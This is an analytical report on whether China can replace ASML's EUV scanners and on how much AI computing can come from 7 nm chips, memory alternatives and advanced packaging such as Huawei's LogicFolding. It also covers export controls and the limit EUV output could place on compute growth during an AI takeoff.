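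Nearly everyone who makes these forecasts has something to gain from them. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn says Beijing may publicise prototypes to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money. These motives fit Langdao well, since its investors include a fund linked to SMIC (Soha, *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*), but they fit the Shenzhen machine less well because China kept it secret.

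ASML benefits from telling shareholders that China is far behind and from telling governments that new controls would help China catch up. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the second argument in October. Banks have clients who own ASML shares, which fell 8% on the day of the Aishengna report. The case for tighter controls depends on China being both a serious threat and unable to replace ASML soon. The Korean academics have a less obvious stake, although their country's chipmakers compete with China's. Ahn can also point to an earlier Chinese 193 nm scanner that drew attention, but he has never heard of it being used in mass production.

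### From first chips to tens of scanners a year

ASML took 11 years to go from the first full-field test chips in 2008 to shipping more than 20 EUV scanners a year in 2019, and a follower should be quicker.

The earlier estimate for a follower allows 6 to 11 years from a complete prototype to products on sale, which gives 2031 to 2036 counting from early 2025. ASML could ship dozens of scanners as soon as chipmakers were ready because its suppliers had prepared for years. China's suppliers would probably need another two or three years to expand, mainly to polish and coat enough mirrors. China might therefore start building tens of scanners a year sometime between 2033 and 2039, about five to nine years after its first chips.

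The lower end seems optimistic given the pace of the immersion programme. SMEE announced its immersion machine in 2023, and Aishengna hopes to make 20 in 2027, after four years of work with Japanese parts on a technology much better understood than EUV. Its customers will still be testing the machines then. The first EUV scanners would also be slow. With 80 W sources, 30 of them would match the output of about ten ASML machines from 2018.

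### Export controls and how they affect the pace

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV scanners to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended its controls to the best immersion scanners. In September 2024 it took over licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that the Dutch still let certain Chinese firms buy the 1980i to make older chips. Brown says the same machine is good enough for 7 nm processors.

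The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would cover all immersion scanners. It would give the Netherlands and Japan time to adopt matching controls, then require the US Commerce Department to impose its own. The Senate version gives the two countries 150 days, plus an extension of up to 90, and the House version gives them 240, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* by amuse on X, which opposes the bill. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century. The Dutch government was still trying to stop the bill.

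If the bill became law that month, exports of immersion scanners could stop between May and August 2027. Aishengna's 20 machines would then have to replace about 90 imports a year.

Restrictions on servicing could have a faster effect. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by ASML's own staff, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). If losing that service cut the running time of China's 340 machines by a tenth, China would lose the equivalent of 34 scanners, more than Aishengna plans to make in 2026 and 2027 together. Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that an earlier Senate text required licences for such work and required officials to refuse them. Negotiators have since dropped the outright ban, but ASML would still need US permission,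 so the effect now depends on how often officials grant it. Chinese factories have prepared for a ban by using independent engineers and parts from unofficial dealers.

Dassen's argument that controls speed up Chinese development is partly right. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China named lithography a strategic technology before the US controls began, so it hardly needs more motivation. But Aishengna needs customers who will run its machines and report problems. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to spend production time on a worse scanner, and a ban on sales would remove that choice. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks a ban on servicing would also let Aishengna hire ASML's staff in China and take ASML's machines apart.

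These advantages would help with immersion scanners much more than with EUV. China has no ASML EUV scanners to dismantle, and local service engineers have worked on lenses rather than EUV mirrors. Tighter controls on components could slow both programmes, since Aishengna buys critical parts from Japan and the Shenzhen team relied on second-hand ones. The MATCH Act would therefore most likely leave China with fewer working scanners for several years, lead to an earlier domestic immersion machine, and do little to change the date of a Chinese EUV scanner.

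## How much computing chips made without EUV provide

A chipmaker without EUV scanners can still make AI processors on a 7 nm process, as TSMC did in 2020 and SMIC does now, but each wafer provides less computing and each calculation uses more electricity. Matching the computing from one N3 wafer takes between two and nine 7 nm wafers by the estimates below, depending on the chip's design and the factory's yield. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most suppliers make with EUV.

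### AI chips on old and new nodes

An AI chip's speed is usually measured in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The speed depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4, and halving the length typically doubles the speed of a chip designed for the shorter format. A fair comparison of nodes therefore uses a single format.

| Chip | Node | Area of compute dies (mm²) | FP16 teraflops | Teraflops per mm² | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
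|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | TSMC N7 | 826 | 312 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | TSMC N5 family | 814 | 989 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200, Blackwell (2024) | TSMC N5 family | about 1,700 | 2,250 | 1.3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | TSMC N3P | about 1,700 | about 5,000 | 2.9 | 22 | 1,800 to 2,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 7 nm class | 1,330 | 800 | 0.60 | 3.2 | no official figure |
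| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | SMIC N+3 | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 4 | no official figure |

Most of the Nvidia figures are the company's own ratings, but Rubin's speed is a round number from Patel and its power figure comes from press reports. The Ascend die areas come from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the 910C's speed is from TrendForce. The 950DT's specifications come from Xu's (2025) keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, except for the FP16 rate, which is assumed to be half the FP8 rate.

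The 910C does about 60% more arithmetic per square millimetre than the A100 on a similar node, so a 7 nm process can do more than the A100 suggests. But the 910C is weak evidence about SMIC. Epoch AI reports that a teardown found dies made by TSMC, from which Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a shell company in 2024.

### What the node contributes

Nvidia made the H100 and Blackwell on nearly the same node, so the difference in speed between them comes almost entirely from design. The H100 reaches 1,979 teraflops at FP8, its shortest floating-point format. The B300, a later version of Blackwell, reaches 13,500 at FP4, or 6.8 times as many. Using two dies instead of one doubles the speed, and each die is about 14% faster at the same format. Moving from FP8 to FP4 doubles the speed again, and extra FP4 circuits add another 50%.

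The A100 and H100 are made on different nodes. The H100 does 3.2 times as much FP16 arithmetic on the same area, with only about 1.5 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from faster clocks, a 75% higher power limit and better design. The newer node made some of the clock increase possible.

Transistor density gives a rough estimate of how much a chip loses by being made on 7 nm instead of N3. Epoch AI puts N3P at about 224 million transistors per mm², 2.1 times the density of N6. TSMC advertised a 30% power saving from N7 to N5 and another 25 to 30% from N5 to N3, which together roughly halve the power at a given speed. A 7 nm version of Rubin's die at the same size would therefore hold about half as many circuits, each drawing about twice the power. It would produce about as much heat as the original while doing about half the computing.

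On-chip memory would lose less in the move because its cells, as Ahmad and Wagner note, have hardly shrunk on TSMC's latest nodes. But spreading the same work over twice as many dies would require moving more data between them.

### Computing per wafer and per watt

The next table converts these speeds into FP16 computing per wafer. A wafer holds about 60 Rubin-size or A100-size dies, 80 910C dies or 143 950 dies. The assumed yields are 60% for N3, 70% for TSMC's mature 7 nm process and 30% for a 910C die at SMIC. At the same defect density as the 910C, the smaller 950 die would have a yield of 48%.

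| Chip and process | Good dies per wafer | Petaflops per wafer | Wafers to match one N3 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin on N3 | 36 | 90 | 1 |
| Rubin's design on TSMC 7 nm | 42 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C on TSMC 7 nm | 56 | 22 | 4.0 |
| A100 on TSMC 7 nm | 42 | 13 | 6.9 |
| Ascend 950 at SMIC | 69 | 17 | 5.2 |
| Ascend 910C at SMIC | 24 | 10 | 9.4 |

The second row is a best case, because no company has put that much arithmetic on a 7 nm die. Matching one N3 wafer would probably take two to four wafers of a new 7 nm chip from an experienced designer.

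Huawei's 950, which has smaller dies than the 910C, provides nearly 80% more computing per SMIC wafer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. The gap with Rubin widens again in short number formats. At FP4, Rubin reaches about 35 petaflops and the 950 only 2, so it would take about nine wafers of the 950 to match one N3 wafer.

The extra electricity needed also depends on the chip's design. Moving Rubin's design to 7 nm would double the electricity needed for the same output. Matching a gigawatt of Rubin chips with A100s would take more, roughly 3 to 3.5 gigawatts, because an A100 does 0.8 teraflops per watt and Rubin does 2.2 to 2.8.

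### The case for reusing TSMC's older factories

In March 2026, Patel's interviewer argued for using older factories. He said that Nvidia's FP16 speed had only tripled between the A100 and the first Blackwell chips, and that designers could repeat some of that gain on 7 nm. He guessed that the world could make about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones. He suggested that even if each 7 nm wafer provided half as much, they might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

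Patel answered that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast chips run a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread its model over 160 processors. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, at about one terabyte a second between nearby chips, and at about a tenth of that between racks. Less capable chips have to send more data over the slow connections, which leaves the processors idle until it arrives.

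As evidence, Patel compared Blackwell with Hopper, the H100's generation. When each user receives 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Blackwell's output is around 20 times Hopper's, although it does arithmetic only two or three times as fast. The interviewer asked whether a designer could join many 7 nm dies in one package. Patel agreed that this would help, but said the same packaging would help 3 nm chips too.

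The 20-fold gap shows that raw speed is a misleading way to compare chips, but it does not measure how much performance is lost by using an older node, because Hopper and Blackwell use nearly the same node. Much of the gap comes from better networking, memory and packaging. A new 7 nm chip could use some of these improvements, though Patel says some of Rubin's features would be impossible on 7 nm.

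Software could recover part of the loss. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel argues that the largest gains come from designing models and chips together, and says that DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Hopper. Developers could do the same for a new 7 nm chip if enough of those chips existed.

Patel accepts that companies might return to 7 nm if they need computing badly enough, and his figures on rental prices support this. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, yet some AI companies have agreed to pay up to $2.40 for chips that are two years old. He says this is because better models have made each chip more valuable and buyers cannot get enough new ones. A buyer who cannot get Rubin at all would be choosing between a 7 nm chip and no chip.

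### CloudMatrix and larger systems

Because its chips are weaker, Huawei connects more of them. CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system links 72 processors in one rack. Every CloudMatrix chip can exchange data with every other, and bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data crosses from one server to another.

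*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 running on 256 of these chips. The system first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Each Ascend chip read 5,655 tokens a second and wrote 1,943, about 90% of the published H100 results for both reading and writing. Converting the model to 8-bit integers, which the Ascend chips need for full speed, hardly changed its scores on 16 benchmarks.

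These are Huawei's own measurements, and they compare its 2025 system with a chip from 2022. They also apply to a fairly slow service, in which each user receives about 20 tokens a second. When Huawei raised each user's speed to 67 tokens a second, each chip's total output fell by 72%, to 538 tokens a second. Patel's 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell is for 100 tokens a second, so older chips look much better for work that doesn't need fast responses.

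SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix system draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the 72-chip Blackwell rack, but does only 1.7 times as much arithmetic. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy. China can probably supply the power, but a company that has to wait for a grid connection would get less than half as much computing from the power it has if it chose CloudMatrix.

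Evidence on training is more limited. Huawei says it trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty of using Ascend chips to Huawei's less mature software, which Chinese AI companies now have a strong incentive to improve.

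Huawei's next system, planned for the end of 2026, would link 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Xu claimed it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system and 6.7 times the computing power. Each Nvidia processor contains two dies, which Xu's figures count separately. By those figures, each Ascend chip would have less than an eighth of the computing power of one Nvidia die. Epoch AI says that chips in a system this large cannot all communicate at full speed at once, so performance will depend on how well software assigns related work to nearby chips.

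Chips may also fall short of their announced specifications. Huawei promised 2 petaflops at FP4 and 128 GB of memory for the Ascend 950PR, a cheaper version of the 950DT. The first card to use it offers 1.56 petaflops and 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*.

### How many 7 nm wafers could go to AI

The interviewer's guess implies about 150,000 7 nm wafers a month, and TSMC's accounts roughly support this. Chips of the 7 nm generation brought in about 14% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, or around $15 billion. At $10,000 a wafer, that is 125,000 wafers a month. SMIC adds 20,000 to 50,000 a month across all its advanced processes, depending on the estimate.

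These factories are already busy making cheaper phone processors, networking chips, controllers for solid-state drives and parts of computer processors. AI companies would have to outbid the current customers, and many of those customers' products would take a year or more to redesign for another node.

If a third of 150,000 wafers a month went to AI, that would be 600,000 wafers a year. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 N3 wafers. The table shows how many gigawatts of Rubin chips the 7 nm wafers could replace, measured by computing power rather than electricity use.

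| 7 nm wafers per N3 wafer | Rubin gigawatts from a third of capacity | From all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Rubin's design) | 6.1 | 18 |
| 4.0 (910C) | 2.7 | 8 |
| 6.9 (A100) | 1.6 | 5 |

With a good new design, diverting a third of capacity would therefore add about 3 to 6 gigawatts' worth of computing a year. That is useful compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts Patel expects the United States to add in 2026, but small compared with the 200 gigawatts a year he calculates EUV scanners could support by the end of the decade. Even using every 7 nm wafer for AI would not provide the interviewer's 50 to 100 gigawatts. Building more 7 nm factories would require immersion scanners, which are also scarce.

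### Memory as a separate limit

Moving the processor to 7 nm saves the EUV passes for logic but not those for memory, which are about 42% of the total for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. It could also increase the number of memory passes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's. If a 7 nm replacement for Rubin had as much memory per unit of computing as Huawei's chips, its DRAM would need about 2.3 million EUV passes per gigawatt, more than the 2 million for Rubin's logic and memory together. To avoid this, a designer would have to give each chip less memory or buy memory made without EUV.

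Micron builds its HBM4 from 1-beta DRAM, which it makes without EUV, and it has roughly a fifth of the HBM market. A 7 nm processor with Micron's HBM would use no EUV. But Nvidia and others already compete for that memory, and they can get more computing out of each gigabyte.

In China, memory limits output more than logic does. At the yields assumed above, 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough for about 8 million Ascend 950 chips a year, and even 5,000 would be enough for 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply HBM for only about 240,000 chips in 2026.

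Huawei gets around this by using several kinds of memory. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The smuggling figures are the most speculative.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to phone memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

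Xu calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI notes that in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT can already make phone memory in quantity, and Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. The 950PR has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei recommends it for processing prompts and reserves the 950DT for generating answers and training.

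Together, the 1.5 million chips would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia is likely to ship in 2026. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year, leaving it more dependent on Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

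Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would support only about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold as it moves to newer nodes and designs. If Chinese memory production grew much faster, Huawei might reach 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. It would then also need far more wafers from SMIC, and the supply of logic chips could limit output more than memory.

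## Advanced packaging and stacked chips

A chipmaker can build a processor by joining several small dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. If it uses EUV only for the dies that benefit most, it can make more processors from the same number of EUV wafers. Packaging can also put more transistors in a processor without finer printing. But a factory still has to pattern the full area of every die, so packaging does not replace the supply of EUV wafers.

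### Four ways to join dies

The table shows roughly how many connections each method could give a 20 by 20 mm die. Many of these connections would carry power rather than signals.

| Method | Pitch of connections | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side on an interposer | about 1 µm, along one edge | 20,000 per wiring layer |
| Stacked with solder bumps | about 40 µm | 250,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, most current products | about 10 µm | 4 million |
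| One logic block split across bonded dies (Huawei, 2026) | 1.5 µm | 180 million |

TSMC's CoWoS, the usual package for AI processors, places the processor and its HBM side by side on an interposer. The interposer needs only single DUV exposures. A large interposer does not fit in the scanner's field, so TSMC prints it in sections whose wires meet at the joins.

The main limit is the length of the processor's edge, because signals to the memory have to cross it. Doubling each side of the processor quadruples its computing power but only doubles the length of its edge. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports that Huawei wants to avoid this mismatch by moving memory, power delivery and optical connections onto the face of the chip.

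Stacking dies allows connections across their whole faces. In HBM and in Intel's Foveros packages, solder bumps join the dies, and copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry power and signals through the silicon. Bumps tens of micrometres wide need only coarse lithography, and molten solder helps pull the dies into alignment. But solder spreads as it melts, so bumps that are too close together short-circuit. *Stack up your chips* (2020) notes that logic makers mostly used this method to join functionally complete dies rather than to divide one circuit between them.

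Hybrid bonding joins stacked chips without solder. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (Tingbo He, 2026) describes how a factory aligns two flat surfaces, presses them together and heats them slowly. The oxide on the two faces bonds first, and then the copper pads expand and fuse. Any scanner can print the pads, so the hard part is keeping the surfaces flat and clean and aligning them accurately. A trapped particle can hold the surfaces apart over an area much wider than itself, and the factory cannot separate a bad stack and try again.

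A factory can bond individual dies to a wafer or bond two whole wafers. Individual dies can differ in size, and the factory can discard the bad ones first, but it has to place them one at a time. Whole wafers are faster to bond and easier to align, but some good dies end up bonded to bad ones. If 67% of the dies on each wafer work, only 45% of the pairs do. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) cites research groups that demonstrated pitches of 2 µm for dies and 0.5 µm for wafers in 2024.

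Splitting one logic block across two dies requires the finest connections. Huawei calls its version LogicFolding. Silicon Semiconductor reports that it needs a pitch below 2 µm and an alignment error below 0.5 µm. This alignment is hard for a bonding machine, although the allowed error is several hundred times what an immersion scanner achieves between layers.

### Smaller dies and older nodes

The yield formula given earlier gives a yield of about 20% for an 800 mm² die and about 67% for a 200 mm² die at 0.2 fatal defects per cm². A wafer holds about 65 of the large dies, of which 13 work. It holds about 306 of the small dies, of which 205 work, enough for 51 four-die processors.

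This gain depends on testing the dies before assembly. If the factory joined four untested dies, all four would work in only 20% of packages (0.67⁴), no better than the single large die. Testing is difficult because hybrid-bonding pads are too small for ordinary probes, and a scratch can spoil the surface. Even with testing, if each die in a package of 12 has a 1% chance of an undetected defect, 11% of the packages fail, and each failure wastes the good dies inside.

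Splitting a chip also lets designers move some circuits to an older node. Cache (on-chip memory) gains little from the latest nodes, and neither do the circuits that send signals off the chip, which need larger transistors. AMD has used both facts in products:

- V-Cache bonds an extra cache die to a processor. AMD reported in 2021 that 64 megabytes of stacked cache made a prototype run games 15% faster on average at the same clock speed. A server version completed 66% more chip-design simulations per hour in AMD's own test. In a later generation, AMD put a 7 nm cache die on a 5 nm processor die.
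- The MI350X, an AI processor, has compute dies made on N3P and base dies made on N6. Ahmad and Wagner list cache, input-output circuits and the network between the compute dies among the contents of the base dies.

V-Cache's speed gains come from the extra cache, so they don't measure how much EUV capacity AMD saved. AMD's next design, the MI450X, gives up some of that saving. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it puts N2 dies on an N3P base, so both layers need many EUV passes. AMD presumably values the better base die more than the EUV capacity, but a worse shortage could reverse that choice.

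### Huawei's first folded chip

Huawei launched the first LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone in autumn 2026. The company says the series is in mass production (Global Times, *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, 2026) but has not published yields.

The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die appears to come from SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one from the older N+2, though neither company has confirmed this. In the fastest processor core, most of the arithmetic circuits sit on the upper die, with their caches directly underneath. About 80,000 through-silicon vias pass through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up 8% of its usable area.

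The two dies have 50 million connections between them, of which 10 to 15% carry signals. Tingbo He says that folding shortened wires by 20% in typical cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths. At the same performance as the previous chip, she reports power savings of 66% for the AI circuits, 58% for graphics and 41% for the fast processor core.

Shorter wires directly account for little of this. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

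C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance it charges, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. In the AI circuits, Huawei lowered the frequency by 63% and the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which on their own would cut power by 84%. The actual saving was 66%, so the new circuits must charge about twice as much capacitance. Huawei had replaced one large and two small cores with four large ones and run them slowly. A flat chip could do the same if it had room for the extra cores.

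The processor core is a better test of folding. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives its voltage as 0.9 volts, down from 1.1. Tingbo He reports a 9% lower frequency. Together, the two reductions would cut power by 39%, close to the 41% measured. Shorter wires probably helped mainly by letting signals arrive sooner, which allowed a lower voltage.

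### Heat in stacked logic

Two layers of active transistors have to shed their heat through the same area. *Thermal Analysis of a 3D Stacked High-Performance Commercial Microprocessor* (2020) simulated a processor split between two bonded dies. According to *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026), simply folding the processor made the heat problem worse, but careful placement of the hot circuits reduced this effect considerably.

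Folding Huawei's signal processor, for example, cut its power use by 25% but its footprint by 40%, so it gave off 24% more heat per square millimetre. Huawei says the 2027 version has fixed this. Its AI circuits ran cooler than before at the old speed, but at full speed their power density was higher than the flat chip's.

Data centres run AI processors near full speed for most of the day, and each package can draw around 2,000 watts, so a phone chip that stays cool at reduced speed is weak evidence that Huawei can fold an AI processor. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, around 2030. A design with cache on the lower die and arithmetic on the upper die would be easier to cool than one with arithmetic on both.

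### Density per square millimetre of package

Huawei says that folding raised its transistor density from 155 to 238 million per mm². It counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Each die therefore averages 119 million per mm², less than the flat chip it replaced. For the same number of transistors, the folded chip uses

2 × 155 / 238 = 1.3

times as much patterned silicon. Techsoda's figures for the processor core give a similar result. Its footprint shrank to 62.5% of the old one, and two layers of that size make 125%. The older process used for the lower die and the space around the vias probably explain much of the increase.

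The extra silicon also lowers yield. Suppose 60% of the flat chips worked. If Huawei bonds whole wafers without selecting dies, and bonding causes no defects, 30% more area at the same defect density lowers the yield to about 51%. Each working chip then takes about 50% more wafer area. LogicFolding can give Huawei a faster phone chip, but SMIC has to make more wafers for the same number of working chips.

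Huawei (2026) expects its chips to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner convert its roadmap to the standard-cell measure used earlier for SMIC's processes, still counting both dies over the area of one:

| Design | Million transistors per mm² of package | Average per die, if two dies |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3, flat | 113 | |
| Huawei, 2030 | 215 | 108 |
| Huawei, 2031 | 295 | 148 |
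| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 460 | 230 |

By 2031, Huawei would therefore have less than two thirds of the density that AMD's 2026 design reaches by the same method. N+3 is dense enough for the 2030 target. To reach 295 million transistors per mm² with two dies, SMIC would need a process slightly denser than TSMC's N5. With three dies, each would need only 98 million per mm², but the design would use 50% more wafers and add another hot layer. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that Huawei is counting on a third layer, some use of EUV, or very aggressive DUV patterning.

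Huawei's forecast of more than 400 million is probably the same target using Huawei's way of counting. The flat chip has 155 million by Huawei's count and 113 million by theirs, and applying the same ratio to 400 million gives about 293 million.

In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, Hutcheson (2026) sees little new in Huawei's theory. That seems fair for stacking in general, but a 1.5 µm pitch in a phone chip is much finer than the pitch in most products on sale.

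### EUV passes saved in one design

The following example starts with an 800 mm² processor made entirely on N3, with 20 EUV passes per wafer. Cache and input-output circuits take up 40% of it. The alternatives divide the same circuits differently:

1. Four 200 mm² dies, all on N3, sit side by side.
2. Four 120 mm² compute dies on N3 sit on two 240 mm² base dies, which hold the cache and input-output circuits. The base dies come from N6, with five EUV passes per wafer, or from a 7 nm process with none.

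The base dies total 480 mm² instead of 320 because the circuits take up more area on the older node and the vias need space. The large die has a yield of 60%, the figure assumed earlier for N3, which includes dies rescued by spare circuits. The smaller dies have the same effective defect density, and 5% of assembled packages fail.

| Design | Processors per N3 wafer | EUV passes per processor | Saving |
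|---|---|---|---|
| One large die | 39 | 0.51 | |
| Four N3 dies | 64 | 0.31 | 39% |
| N3 dies on N6 base | 116 | 0.22 | 57% |
| N3 dies on 7 nm DUV base | 116 | 0.17 | 66% |

The stacked designs contain 960 mm² of silicon, a fifth more than the original. They save EUV passes because the factory throws away less silicon and makes half of the rest on an older node. The saving would be smaller if designers could already rescue more of the large dies. At a yield of 90%, the saving with the 7 nm base would be about 53%. The example also leaves out the area taken up by links between the small dies.

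If all 55,000 N3 wafers that Patel counts for a gigawatt of Rubin chips were used for large dies like this one, the 7 nm base would cut the gigawatt's total EUV passes, including those for memory, by about 730,000, from 2.03 million to 1.3 million (36%). The reduction would be smaller for chips that already have separate input-output dies.

Each gigawatt would need about 21,000 wafers of 7 nm base dies. A third of the world's 7 nm capacity (600,000 wafers a year) could supply 29 gigawatts and save enough EUV passes for another 10 gigawatts of the original design. Using the same wafers for complete 7 nm processors would replace only 3 to 6 gigawatts of Rubin chips, by the earlier estimate. Base dies are therefore probably a better use of old factories, if designers can cool the stacks and customers will redesign their chips.

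### Three-dimensional DRAM

Bonding finished memory dies, as HBM makers do, doesn't reduce the amount of lithography needed, because each die has already been through every exposure. In three-dimensional DRAM, by contrast, one exposure and a deep etch would shape cells in many layers at once, as they do in NAND.

The cells could also be much larger. A current DRAM cell covers about 33 by 38 nm. If a maker laid the cell on its side and made it 500 nm long and 80 nm wide, a single immersion exposure could print it. The cell would cover 32 times as much area, so the maker would need 32 layers to match today's density. The hard part would then be growing uniform layers, etching deep holes and fitting a capacitor into each cell, rather than printing fine lines.

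SK hynix reported in 2024 that 56.1% of the cells worked in a five-layer test version of three-dimensional DRAM. The company's 2025 roadmap schedules the technology for between 2029 and 2031, which agrees with Patel's forecast. Nikon (2026) also expects three-dimensional structures to spread in DRAM but gives no date.

If the new DRAM needed no EUV, it would remove the 850,000 passes that memory takes per gigawatt. Together with the 7 nm base dies, that would leave about 450,000 passes, less than a quarter of the original total. But few factories are likely to have converted before the early 2030s.

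Logic makers cannot copy this approach. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) found that the extra density from stacking four transistors did not readily carry over to complete circuits. Memory repeats one cell and shares wires among many cells, while logic has irregular wiring and needs access to individual transistors in each layer.

### Whether packaging becomes the next limit

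A shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity held back Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024. In response, TSMC roughly doubled that capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. ASML, by comparison, plans to expand EUV production by only 30% a year.

Demand for interposers would still be large. At 2,000 watts per package, a gigawatt could power at most 500,000 Rubin packages. At 12 interposers per wafer, those packages would need up to 42,000 wafers. Fifty gigawatts a year would need up to 175,000 interposer wafers a month, more than the 150,000 that Patel's interviewer assumed for TSMC's 3 nm output. Packaging could limit production again for a year or two if demand jumped, but chipmakers can add interposer lines without EUV or the best immersion scanners.

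Hybrid bonding would be harder to expand. At an assumed 1,000 dies an hour, the worked design would need slightly more than one bonding machine per gigawatt, or nearly 60 for 50 gigawatts a year. Even at a fifth of that speed, the number would be manageable. Factories would probably need less time to get the machines than to learn to test the dies, keep particles out and reach the assumed 95% assembly yield on large, hot processors.

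China has another reason to prefer bonding whole wafers. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted by techsoda, says export controls cover machines that bond individual dies, while wafer bonders from the Austrian company EV Group are easier to obtain. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura and Piotech, also supply equipment for the 1.5 µm pitch. China could therefore expand wafer bonding fairly quickly, but it would still need SMIC to make both wafers and could not discard bad dies before bonding.

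## How far the alternatives loosen the limit during a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research or industry so much that capability and demand for computing rise far faster than before. Some analysts think the output of EUV scanners would cap the growth of computing in such a period, whatever buyers offered to pay. By the estimates below, the alternatives to EUV would raise that cap by 5 to 25% after three years and 10 to 37% after five. Demand would be growing so fast that the extra capacity would postpone the shortage by only months.

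### The case for a hard limit

The argument depends on five claims:

1. A takeoff needs many more AI chips as well as better software.
2. Competitive AI chips need EUV.
3. ASML and its suppliers cannot expand much faster than they plan to, even with unlimited money.
4. Electricity, data centres and packaging can expand faster than ASML.
5. No other way of making chips can grow quickly enough to fill the gap.

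Most of Patel's version of this argument concerns 2028 to 2030. He says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built one in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Enverus, an energy consultancy, also argues that enough capital can buy more power, land and cooling, but not more advanced wafers unless chipmakers install more EUV scanners.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI instead expected power to run short first and chip manufacturing second. Packaging has also lagged demand. According to TrendForce, TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, but SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026) reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and that the shortage has spread to packaging equipment and materials.

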